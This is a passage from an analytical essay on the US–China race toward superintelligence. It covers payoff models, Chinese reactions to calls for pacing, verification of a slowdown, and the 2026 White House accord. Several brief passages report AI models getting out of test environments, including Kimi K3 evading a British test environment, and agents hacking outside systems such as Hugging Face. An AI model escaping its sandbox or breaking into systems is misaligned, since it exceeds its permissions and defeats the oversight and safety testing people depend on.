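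Katzke and Futerman think the race is a *trust dilemma*, also called a stag hunt. Each side would rather neither raced than win by racing alone, because winning is so dangerous. But each side will race if it expects the other to. An agreement not to race can therefore last without punishments, as long as each side is confident enough that the other is keeping it.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, get from one game to the other by changing the payoffs. They start with payoffs that represent the view of people who favour racing. They lower the value of both sides racing because of the risks, and the value of racing alone because a lead might not be decisive. They then raise the value of mutual restraint because cooperation would bring its own benefits and might reduce the risk of war.

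The payoffs also determine how confident a country must be that its rival is holding back. If q is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is the better choice when q times the value of mutual restraint exceeds q times the value of racing alone plus (1 − q) times the value of both racing. (Holding back while the rival races is worth 0 in all these versions.)

| Version | Neither races | Racing alone | Both race | Confidence needed |
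|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, racing view | 3 | 4 | 2 | No level is enough |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, final | 5 | 3 | 1 | 33% |
| Katzke and Futerman | 10 | 2 | 1 | 11% |

Katzke and Futerman conclude from illustrative numbers that checks on an agreement could be far from perfect and still be good enough. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of their own payoffs matters, not the sizes, but two sets of payoffs with the same order still give answers that differ by a factor of three.

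A philosophy teacher writing on the forum LessWrong connects the payoffs to an estimate of risk. In *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a country that builds superintelligence alone either wins or causes doom, and if nobody builds it nothing changes. Building alone is then worse than mutual restraint once the chance of doom exceeds

value of winning ÷ (value of winning + cost of doom)

The threshold is 10% if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, 1% if it is 99 times as bad, and 50% if the two are equal. The formula doesn't include how bad it is to lose, because nobody loses to a rival when neither side builds. So someone who intensely fears a Chinese victory can't use that fear alone to show that the race is a prisoner's dilemma.

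Fear of losing still matters, because it raises how sure each side must be that the other will hold back. Suppose the chance of doom is 20%, winning is worth 1 and doom is worth -9. If losing to the rival is worth 0, a country should hold back when it is at least 29% sure that its rival will too. If losing is as bad as winning is good, it needs to be 44% sure, and if losing is three times as bad, 62% sure. Framing the issue around espionage could therefore wreck an agreement that would have suited both sides. It raises the confidence they need, and constant warnings about the rival's spies are likely to make each side less sure of the other.

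None of these arguments works for a government that considers defeat as bad as extinction and doubts that its rival will stop. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, a government believes it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it doesn't build, it sees a 20% chance that China will, leading to either Chinese dominance or loss of control, which it considers equally terrible. Building is then the smaller risk. Katzke and Futerman reply that an agreement could change the 20% chance that China builds it.

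### How costly would losing control have to be?

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve a country's own interest. Each of two countries either races or pauses. If neither loses control of AI, winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. Loss of control harms both countries by C. Armstrong and colleagues assumed that a rival's victory could be as bad as a disaster. In the newer model, C can be any size, so a disaster can be much worse than defeat.

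A country that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control, a figure the paper bases on surveys in which many researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes of this kind. A country that pauses has no chance of losing control, but is less likely to win. Suppose the other country is pausing. Racing raises one's chance of winning from P to a higher number, P′. It also puts 15% of those wins at risk, and each win that goes wrong turns a gain of 1 into a loss of C. Pausing is therefore the better choice if

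0.15 × P′ × (1 + C) ≥ W × (P′ − P)

If two equally capable countries compete in a winner-takes-all contest (W = 1), racing against a country that pauses raises the chance of winning from 50% to 82% under one of the paper's settings. The condition then holds if C, the ratio of how bad losing control is to how good a safe victory is, is at least about 1.6. If C is above about 8.9, each country would pause even if the other raced.

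Two changes make a pause easier. One is a smaller winner's advantage. The other is a higher value of σ, the paper's measure of uncertainty about the technology, which makes racing less of a help in winning. These are the results for equal countries:

| Winner's advantage (W) | Uncertainty (σ) | Chance of winning by racing against a pause | Mutual pause can last if C is above | Each pauses regardless if C is above |
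|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 82% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 82% | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 68% | 0.8 | 2.2 |

Between the last two columns, the countries are in a trust dilemma. Below the lower value they race.

If one country is well ahead, the result can also be what Roussel and colleagues call Subversion, in which the leader pauses while its rival races. With W at 1 and σ at 0.1, a leader with an advantage of 0.2 on their scale has an 88% chance of winning if both pause, and 62% if only its rival races. Once C exceeds about 1.4, the leader prefers to pause even if its rival doesn't, but the follower goes on racing until C reaches about 3.6. So a clear leader can have good reason to slow down alone, even though its rival will use the time to catch up.

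The model makes a pause look better than a real one would be. When both countries pause in the model, one of them still wins, and there is no risk. This resembles slow, perfectly safe development more than a ban. Under a ban, neither country would get the benefits, and existing systems would still pose some risk.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see losing control of AI as damaging. They cite a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which more than 30,000 people signed, and a statement that year, signed by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In polls that year, 61% of Americans thought AI posed risks to humanity. Governments responded with an American executive order on AI safety, a declaration by 28 countries at Bletchley Park in Britain, and new public institutes for testing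 AI.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because most of it dates from 2023 and 2024, and President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. Rendall and colleagues find that his administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned. More recent events fit the claim better. Fudenberg and Koh report that after Amodei called for pacing in September 2026, the heads of other American AI companies supported it and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter asking the US government to back international work on it. But the model applies only if both countries see a high cost, and almost all of this evidence concerns the West. The LessWrong post mentions a recent speech in which Xi Jinping referred to loss of control, but its author is unsure how to interpret it.

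### Arguments that do not depend on the payoffs

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make several arguments against racing that don't depend on a payoff table. One is that solving alignment would not make a race safe. They list five kinds of catastrophe: misaligned AI taking over, people misusing AI that obeys them, a war to stop a rival's project, a series of disruptions that causes society to break down, and a gradual transfer of power to AI because nobody can compete without it. Alignment removes only the takeover risk. Preventing most of the others requires laws, treaties or changes in institutions, which AI research can't speed up very much.

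They also argue that safety research is worth less in a race. Much of it consists of tests that reveal when a system is dangerous, and these help only if the developer can stop. A government that treats every delay as a defeat will not act on the warnings.

Defenders of racing reply that alignment researchers need more capable models, both to study and to help with the work, so slowing AI down would slow alignment too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that if racing doubles the speed of progress, each generation of models is the latest for only half as long, so researchers have half the time to learn from it before a more dangerous one replaces it. Slower development still reaches the same models and allows more work on each. This seems right as long as the number of people and computers working on safety doesn't rise with the speed of progress, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect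 competition to reduce that number.

They do not claim that a country should never race, and they take no position on what it should do if its rival were certain to race regardless. They think that situation is unrealistic, because a country's decision to race is one of the things that persuades its rival to race.

Rendall and colleagues also argue that each country has a selfish reason to give its alignment methods away, because it gains nothing if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A shared method that made AI safer without slowing its development would reduce the danger whoever was ahead. The enmity model leaves out this possibility because it assumes that safety always reduces speed. The method would need to be separable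 from research that makes models more capable, because otherwise sharing it would shorten the lead.

### What the models leave out

The models' conclusions depend on payoffs that nobody has measured. Researchers assign numbers to victory, defeat and extinction, and different numbers can turn a race that nothing could stop into one that a modest amount of trust would end. The models are more useful for identifying which beliefs matter. Someone who thinks the race is a prisoner's dilemma has to believe that the risk of losing control is low, or that the harm from losing control would not be much greater than the benefit of winning.

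Governments act on the payoffs they perceive, so leaders who doubt that AI could escape control will race even when the situation is really a trust dilemma. The enmity model shows what happens when enmity (e) rises, but we would need evidence about what officials do to know whether talk about spies raises it.

Most of the models also treat a country as one person with one set of goals. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that an American government faces an election every four years and may prefer a quick success to a safer long-term result. The race in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) has two identical players and leaves out private companies.

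Including companies in the models could change the results considerably. In the enmity model with known abilities, and with e and μ both equal to 1, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 67% to 83%. Several American companies compete with each other as well as with China. If one of them cuts its safety work because a domestic competitor is close behind, less fear of China would not fix the problem. Fudenberg and Koh model two companies and suggest that their results might also apply to the United States and China, but their model has no governments above the companies. A model with one player per country cannot separate pressure from foreign rivals from pressure from domestic competitors.

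## Would China keep racing if the United States slowed down?

China is certainly competing hard in AI, but there is much less evidence that its government is racing to build superintelligence. People who say China will not stop usually assume that it is, and that it would carry on whatever the United States did. Nobody knows how China would respond to an American offer to slow down together, because Washington has not made one.

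### Signs that China wants to be first

In 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, set the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The latest Five-Year Plan makes the use of AI one of the government's main development strategies. Local governments offer AI companies funding and cheaper rent, according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026).

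Some Chinese company leaders talk about superintelligence much as Americans do. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, told a company conference in September 2025 that superintelligence was the ultimate goal and human-level AI only a stage on the way. Tang Jie, a co-founder of the AI company Zhipu, evidently considers recursive self-improvement a real prospect, since he recently argued that it will require international cooperation (quoted in Thorbecke 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*).

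China's armed forces want AI too. The government's 2019 defence white paper described "intelligent warfare" as on the horizon. But drones and missile targeting don't need superintelligence, and neither do most of the factories and public services that the Five-Year Plan covers. This evidence shows that China wants to be strong in AI and that a few executives have larger ambitions, but not that the state has a project to reach superintelligence first.

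### Signs that China cares more about adoption

Scott Alexander's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on Astral Codex Ten, describes a Chinese strategy that some observers call "fast follow". Alexander estimates that the United States has about ten times as much compute as China, which he considers worth a lead of one to two years. China expects to need about ten years to catch up in chips. Until then it accepts worse models and uses smuggled chips and stolen American advances to keep the gap at one or two years instead of four or five. It hopes to win by using AI more widely, so that its models might be running factories and flying drones while slightly better American ones answer questions in data centres.

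Alexander infers that Chinese leaders don't really believe in superintelligence. If they did, lagging by one or two years would alarm them, because the United States might reach superintelligence while China was still approaching it. He names Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, as an exception. But DeepSeek has much less money than the American giants, so the Chinese state would have to drive any comparable build-up of data centres.

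However, a government that believed in superintelligence but couldn't buy enough chips might still follow closely and focus on applications. Alexander also bases much of his account on personal conversations. A large, state-led programme to build data centres for training frontier models would be better evidence of Chinese aims than the present strategy.

Rendall and colleagues reach a similar view from public behaviour. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and China does not, at least in public, talk or act as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They conclude that "only Washington appears to be promulgating the narrative" of such a race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who argues that American actors constructed and promoted almost all of this narrative, and that technology companies did much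 of the lobbying. They also cite a 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence.

The Chinese government keeps many secrets, so its public silence is weak evidence. Rendall and colleagues are more convincing when they warn that China might start racing because Americans insist that it already is. China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, expressed a fear much like the American one when he wrote in September 2026 that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure (The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, 2026).

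### If the United States slowed down alone

China would probably continue at its own pace. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group, quoted in *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026), expects Xi to pursue his own agenda and thinks Xi sees AI as a once-in-a-lifetime chance to change the technological balance of power. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (2026), a LessWrong explainer by josefely, treats a unilateral slowdown as unworkable for game-theoretic reasons and examines ways to verify a joint one.

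Even if China kept going, it might not overtake the United States. *America First*, a 2026 essay, argues that only the United States can produce a frontier model, and asks whether it could therefore set the pace of AI alone. The essay points out that the need for coordination assumes China would otherwise get ahead. If Chinese developers depend on distillation and on copying American research, as Anthropic and Alexander both believe, they would have less to copy if the United States slowed down. They could close the gap and then find the next step harder, with a tenth of the compute. How much harder is uncertain, since nobody has seen Chinese companies try to lead. Anyone who claims both that China depends on American advances and that it would overtake the United States during a pause needs to explain how China would make the next advances itself.

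### How China answered the call for pacing

In his essay of 12 September 2026 calling for pacing, Amodei asked American companies to slow down first, and wanted the United States eventually to bring China under similar limits. He also asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, partly to keep the lead of democracies over autocracies "as large as possible".

Chinese officials replied to the second half. The commerce ministry called the essay proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). The technology commentator Xiang Ligang objected that Amodei wanted China to cooperate while trying to slow it down and widen the American lead. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, warned that fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition would only hamper global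 governance of AI.

Global Times, a newspaper that belongs to the Chinese Communist Party, published several articles criticizing American calls for a slowdown. In *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (Global Times, 2026), the analyst Zhang Xiaorong described the proposal as an attempt by the front-runners to turn a short-term lead into lasting barriers for everyone else. The newspaper cited Anthropic's new contracts for computing power, worth well over $100 billion, as evidence that the company was not slowing down. In *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), Chinese experts argued that the American companies asking for a slowdown and the officials refusing one both wanted to contain China. One of them, Ma Jihua, predicted that no company would actually slow down. Amodei has since announced that Anthropic will delay training its next model by at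 least six weeks, which is a small counterexample.

In Huxiu's *美国AI减速论暗战背后，又为中国设下“鸿门宴”* (2026), the commentator Li Yuhua compares the proposal to the Hongmen banquet, a feast in ancient China at which the host's adviser planned to have the guest killed. Li warns that if China joins, tests of its models, monitoring of its compute and checks by outsiders could turn American industry standards into international rules that limit China's ability to catch up. If China refuses, Li writes, others will accuse it of shirking responsibility for AI safety.

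Amodei and others use the comparison with Cold War arms control to argue that a deal is feasible, but it may put Chinese listeners off. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, Mark Beall recalls telling a Chinese counterpart in Beijing that the United States and the Soviet Union took more than a decade to build nuclear coordination after the Cuban missile crisis. The counterpart replied that this "did not end well for the Soviet Union".

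Chinese state media and officials have reasons to exaggerate their indignation, but they also have a real complaint. Lian Jye Su of the research company Omdia, quoted in The News International, says China is "definitely not receptive" to a pause designed by American companies because it regards AI as a core part of its sovereignty and has spent years narrowing the gap. China has little reason to sign a deal that keeps it in second place while the chip controls continue, so its refusal is almost no evidence of whether it would accept a deal on equal terms.

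### China's own concern about losing control

Chinese policy documents suggest that officials take the risk of losing control of AI seriously. If they didn't, no terms for slowing down would interest them. In September 2024 China's internet regulator supervised an AI safety framework which stated that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The 2025 edition added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and the principle of preventing loss of control. In May 2026 the regulator issued guidelines on AI agents that require developers to be able to detect and block improper behaviour. In July Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that AI should always remain under human control.

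The government published the third edition of the framework in September 2026, the same week it rejected Amodei's proposal. The new edition covers autonomous agents and recursive self-improvement. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia University quoted by The News International, sees "more common ground than people might assume" between Amodei and the Chinese government. The new edition also makes Alexander's claim that China doesn't believe in self-improving AI seem out of date, at least for the officials who write such documents. Taking self-improvement seriously could make a government more cautious or more eager to achieve it first.

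Chinese companies have started to do more safety work. According to Thorbecke, only 3.6% of 857 model releases from 2021 to mid-September 2026 came with a safety report from the developer. Since then, Tencent has published an 81-page report with outside evaluations of frontier risks, DeepSeek has commissioned a test of whether its model could escape human control, and Moonshot has reduced the hacking ability of its latest model. Moonshot has reason to be careful because in August its Kimi K3 got around the barriers of a British government test environment, much as American models have done.

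The Communist Party also has its own reason to worry about AI that nobody controls. Chen, the security minister, called AI a direct threat to the party's rule and asked for more government oversight. Thorbecke expects such self-interest to achieve more than a summit agreement. This doesn't prove that China would slow down, since a government can regulate AI agents at home and still want the strongest models. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, cautions that neither government seems prepared for a real loss-of-control incident.

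### Trading throttling for pacing

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib argue that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be ready to threaten China with throttling to get a deal that binds both countries.

An example with invented numbers shows why the argument needs both parts. Suppose China values its options like this:

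| China's option | Value to China |
|---|---|
| Keep going under today's controls | 4 |
| Slow down together, on equal terms | 3 |
| Keep going after the United States throttles it | 2 |
| Accept permanent second place | 1 |

Without a threat, China rejects even the equal deal, because refusing is worth 4 to it and the deal is worth 3. If it believes that refusing will lead to throttling, refusing is worth only 2, so it accepts. But the threat isn't enough to make China accept the one-sided deal, which is worth only 1. A tougher threat might push the value of refusing below 1, but China would then be signing under duress and would have a strong incentive to cheat.

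On these numbers, the United States also has to lift its controls once China agrees, because China gains nothing by signing if they stay in place. Amodei's September essay has this problem, since it calls for both cooperation and the controls.

Chips are the obvious thing to restrict. Alexander cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, of how much compute each country would add in 2026. The United States would add 31 times as much as China if there were no smuggling, 10 times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate, and about twice as much if Washington allowed sales of advanced chips. American policy can therefore change the ratio about fifteenfold, which gives Washington a lot of bargaining power.

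The most serious objection to the plan is that a threat to throttle China would confirm what Chinese commentators already say about American motives. Chinese leaders who believe that the United States wants to contain them may expect throttling whether or not they sign, so the threat would give them no reason to agree. To give them one, Washington would have to state in advance which controls it would lift and what China would have to do in return.

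The threat also has to be credible, and American policy on chips has been inconsistent. Rendall and colleagues note that the government has repeatedly loosened its export controls, for example by allowing Nvidia to ship H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, says the United States faces a choice between making deals with China and strictly enforcing its controls. Goldstein and Salib's plan requires a government that can do both in turn.

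China could also restrict exports in return, as it did during the tariff dispute of 2025 with rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and motors. It could speed up its own chip industry, although Alexander thinks it will do that whatever the United States does. He expects China to be able to compete seriously on compute by about 2035, so the threat weakens every year.

Equal terms are also hard to define. Alexander points out that a treaty banning both countries from building more advanced AI would stop the United States from doing what it is best at, while China could keep developing chips and emerge from the pause stronger. He thinks a fair treaty would have to wait five to ten years until China's chips had caught up, restrict Chinese chip development, or compensate the United States. Li fears the opposite, that a joint slowdown would preserve the American lead. Both fears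 could be sincere, so negotiators would first have to agree on how a pause would affect each side.

Finally, the plan assumes that the United States wants to slow down, since China cannot accept a mutual slowdown that the American government rejects. President Trump responded to Amodei's essay that it "won't stop our progress", and wrote that the only guardrail the country needs is a strong and smart president.

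### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

In November 2024, Presidents Xi and Biden set a modest precedent by agreeing in Lima that a human, not AI, must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026) takes that agreement as its starting point for further cooperation.

Before Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent named weaponisation and runaway AI as two risks that needed the leaders' attention. In Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), a research centre in Shanghai credited the visit with putting AI issues on a more pragmatic footing.

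Shortly before the presidents met again in September, Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA said any agreement was "a long way" off. He thought Xi wanted a serious dialogue on the safety of frontier models, but the two sides had not agreed on the role of government or on which models to test and how. After the meeting, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported. Such a channel could help if agents like those that attacked Hugging Face broke into systems in the other country, because a government that quickly receives an explanation is less likely to mistake an accident for an attack.

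In November the leaders met at a summit in Shenzhen. Trump told reporters that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China's official account had one line on AI, calling for more communication and for keeping it "always under human control". Bessent said the leaders had also agreed not to let AI act autonomously in major military actions. Voice of America noted that this agreement appeared in no written statement after the talks.

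None of these results limits how fast either country develops AI. The dialogue and the incident channel are useful because negotiators need somewhere to work out definitions and tests. But the parts closest to a commitment exist only as remarks to reporters, so neither government can hold the other to them.

### Checking that the other side has slowed down

Any meaningful deal would need verification. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of superintelligence, propose an agreement led by the United States and China. It would limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research, but still allow people to use today's safe systems. Verification is central to the proposal because the parties do not trust each other.

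Limits on scale are the easier part to verify. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, so a country can learn something about its rival's projects from satellite images and chip sales without anyone's permission. Further checks need cooperation, such as inspectors in data centres or chips that report their location and use. Safety advocates already support tracking chips this way, and Alexander says it would also make smuggling much harder.

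Research is harder to check. A team that finds a more efficient way to train models may leave no trace outside its own computers. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI, unlike planes or missiles, is hard to count, and that tests of a system's abilities are often inaccurate. They expect better algorithms to eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, and a limit on the largest data centres would then fail. Models with public weights, which Chinese companies favour, add to the problem because anyone can train them further.

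In a trust dilemma, the checks don't have to be perfect. Take the earlier example of a country that needs to be 62% sure of its rival's restraint. Suppose that it thinks its rival is as likely to cheat as not, and that inspectors would catch 70% of cheating and never raise a false alarm. If they find nothing, the chance that the rival is complying rises to

0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 77%

Suppose a country is 50% confident that its rival is complying with a deal, and needs to be 62% confident to keep its own side. If inspectors would catch only 20% of cheating, a clean report raises its confidence to 56%, so it races. Inspectors would need to catch about 39% of cheating for a clean report to raise its confidence to 62%.

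The inspectors also have to find the cheating in time. If a secret project needs two years to gain a decisive advantage, an inspection every six months leaves time to respond. If self-improving AI could shorten that to three months, the inspection might come too late. Both governments would then have to accept much closer monitoring of their most secret projects, and Rendall and colleagues doubt that states would allow it. China would find this especially hard to accept if, as Li expects, the inspectors applied American standards.

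## Does a focus on rivals and spies make governments less willing to accept safety delays?

In September 2026 several of the most senior people in the US government refused to slow AI down and gave China as the reason. Their statements alone don't show that fear of China caused the refusal, because they might have refused anyway if they doubt that AI is dangerous or if a slowdown would cost American companies money. Critics of the espionage-centred framing have to explain how the fear would lead to the refusal and find evidence that it does.

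### Why the choice of threat matters

International relations scholars Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver developed the idea of *securitisation* in the 1990s. A politician securitises an issue by presenting it as a threat to the survival of something the audience values, usually the nation. If the audience agrees, the government can take measures that people would reject in ordinary politics, such as holding suspects without trial after a terrorist attack. Audiences don't always agree. When officials in parts of the United States presented Covid-19 as an emergency that justified closing businesses, many people resisted because they were more worried about the economy.

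*The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (Werner 2024) applies the idea to AI. AI companies used to describe their work as a project for all humanity, but from about 2022 they and their investors increasingly described it as a contest with China that one side might win for good. Werner thinks the new description was almost the only way to get both parties in Washington to support public investment, and that it also helped companies head off unwanted regulation. But Chinese leaders heard it too, and if they believe that the loser will be permanently subjugated, they have good reason to speed up.

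Someone who describes AI as a matter of national survival can mean two different things, and each supports different emergency measures:

| | China is the threat | AI itself is the threat |
|---|---|---|
| What has to survive | The nation | People everywhere, including in China |
| Typical emergency measures | Secrecy, chip controls, support for data centres | Limits on training, outside testing, a treaty |
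| Effect of a delay | The rival gains time | Safety researchers gain time |

A safety delay helps against the danger of unaligned AI but may worsen the threat from rival states, so an official who worries about both has to rank them when deciding whether to delay.

As a government learns more about what AI could do, it may therefore become less cautious at first and more cautious later. Officials who think of AI as an ordinary industry may slow it over concerns such as lost jobs or harm to children. Officials who come to believe that AI will decide which country dominates the world have a reason to override those concerns. If they also conclude that superintelligence would endanger their own country whoever built it, they have a reason to stop it. Katzke and Futerman wrote *The Manhattan Trap* to persuade people of that last view. A campaign that convinces officials of AI's power but not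 of its danger could leave them with the least cautious of these views.

Concern for national security can lead to restraint. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences, partly because each expected the other to respond to new defences by building more missiles. A similar agreement on superintelligence would require officials to believe that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage, that China would not accept defeat, and that each country could see what the other was building. An official who suspects that China has hidden data centres, or who is confident that nobody can attack American data centres, has much less reason to hold back.

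### The steps from theft to speed

If an intelligence agency reports that Chinese spies have copied files from an American AI company, the obvious response is better security. Critics think officials who dwell on such reports also start to resist safety delays, but that takes several further steps, and a government could stop at any of them.

A focus on rivals and spies would make officials less willing to accept safety delays only if they started measuring success in months of lead. They might do so because theft matters mainly by shortening the lead, and it is natural to judge other policies by the same measure. But theft is also a reason not to hurry. Suppose an American company finishes a new model every 12 months and Chinese spies copy each one two months later, so China is two months behind. If the company rushes and finishes one every nine months, China is still two months behind,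 although two months now represents somewhat more progress. Better security would lengthen the lead much more reliably, which fits the Harrises' view that there is no real lead without it.

A focus on spies would also direct officials' attention to enemies outside the laboratory. A security service hunting for spies vets employees and watches for intruders, but it has no particular reason to ask whether the model will do what its developers intend. Companies can neglect that question even when no spies are involved. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a New York Times report that OpenAI executives brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

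An incident like the attack on Hugging Face can correct this mistake, because nobody could blame a foreign power for it. But if terrorists or a foreign state had used AI to carry out the same attack, many officials would have concluded that America needed stronger AI sooner.

The next step is that officials count a delay only as a loss. Suppose a three-month delay would cut the chance of losing control of AI from 10% to 5%, but raise the chance that China pulls ahead from 20% to 22%. An official who considers the two outcomes equally disastrous sees the total risk fall from 30% to 27% and accepts the delay. An official who considers only the lead sees the risk rise from 20% to 22% and refuses. The second official never weighs the two dangers against each other, unlike a team in the enmity model, which weighs both and cuts safety because it dreads its rival's victory. This step fails if someone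 involved in the decision insists on considering both risks, or if officials doubt that a short delay would shrink the lead, for instance because they think Chinese developers depend on copying American models.

Finally, secrecy can keep out the people who would ask for a delay. If spies are the main danger, every outsider who sees a model, including evaluators and academics, is a possible leak. In September 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published a coalition letter asking the White House to release its framework for reviewing frontier models. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argues that Congress needs the framework to write good laws and that the public should be able to oversee the government's reviews. The letter is not evidence that fear of spies kept the framework private, since governments withhold documents for many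 reasons.

Secrecy and outside review can also coexist. Governments give security clearances to contractors who build weapons, and could give them to AI evaluators. OpenAI let outsiders investigate the Hugging Face attack and publish what they found.

### What officials have said

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has come closest to the reasoning that critics describe. In June 2026 he named China getting ahead as America's biggest risk on AI (Seth, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026). On 8 September he said America couldn't pause because the Chinese wouldn't, and if they pulled ahead, "then nothing else matters". He was describing what would follow a Chinese lead, so he may still care about alignment while America is ahead. But if nothing else would matter once China led, it is hard to imagine a safety benefit large enough to justify risking that.

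Bessent's remark came in the same week as warnings from inside the AI companies. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Axios reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. So the officials who rejected a pause could not have thought only outsiders wanted one.

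A week later House Speaker Mike Johnson gave the same reason. In Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026), he argued that a moratorium would make the United States lose its edge, with serious consequences for "every American family". He also rejected an international agency to regulate AI, but he thought companies should slow down if they wanted to, and he supported independent auditors and more transparency from developers.

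On 26 September, President Trump said that people who want to put brakes on AI are trying to stop American progress "because we're leading China by a lot" (ChinaTechNews, *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026, reposted from Al Jazeera). He also gave the lead as his reason for not working with China on the technology. Aschenbrenner and Anthropic want a lead partly because it would give the United States room to be careful. Trump was confident that the country had such a lead, but he treated it as something to protect rather than as a chance to take more care.

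In the same remarks, Trump compared fears about AI to global warming and the Russia investigation, which he considers hoaxes. Someone who believes the danger is invented would refuse a safety delay even without competition from China. His statement therefore supports the critics less than Bessent's does, although he mentions China more proudly.

Politicians talked this way before the September debate. The administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race", proposed to remove barriers to AI development and made global dominance its main goal. Vice President Vance worried that if America paused for safety, its people might end up "enslaved" to AI under Chinese control. Democrats make similar arguments. Arbel and Tokson quote Senator Chuck Schumer's warning that if America falls behind China on AI, it will fall behind everywhere.

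Supporters of a 10-year moratorium on state AI laws, which Congress considered in 2025, also invoked competition with China. The leader of a technology trade group called the moratorium important to the race against China, and advertisements for it warned against letting China get the upper hand. Around the same time, Senator Ted Cruz said America would win by innovating faster, not by burdening developers with European-style rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes the arms-race story as a political tool that limits regulation at home and reduces international initiatives to statements of principle.

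But the argument failed in that case. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. Schumer and other senators who spoke of a race with China voted to let states keep making their own rules. The vote shows that senators could believe in the race and still refuse to remove regulation for its sake. It doesn't show that they rejected the idea of a race, because they had other reasons to protect state powers, including state laws on child safety.

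### What the administration accepted

On 29 September, three weeks after Bessent ruled out a pause, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned, during both training and deployment.
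2. A separate team inside the company checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls independently.
4. A committee of independent board members receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

The companies also agreed to ensure that their models don't break into computer systems in unintended ways, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta admitted that their models had done so or had got out of test environments.

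Officials who spoke constantly about China still asked companies to check whether their models were aligned, which counts against the view that fear of China makes a government ignore the danger from AI itself. They asked after incidents that the AI had obviously caused, which fits the idea that people choose their response according to the threat they face at the time.

The Accord is much weaker evidence that the government will accept delays. None of its four layers, as Mascellino describes them, requires a company to hold back a model while it fixes a problem. The agreement is voluntary and creates no new legal duties, though it leaves room for later laws. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu sums up its terms as an instruction to press ahead, be optimistic and let the companies police themselves. The same day, Trump backed a rapid expansion of data centres, according to The Straits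 Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), which also reported his plan for a 10-person board to oversee AI safety.

The people involved disagreed about what they had signed. Amodei called the Accord "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were already taking responsibility for safety. It will become clear whether Amodei or Sacks was right only if auditors find a serious problem in a new model and the company has to choose between fixing it and releasing the model on schedule. Some companies have already delayed work for safety reasons, but not because of the Accord.

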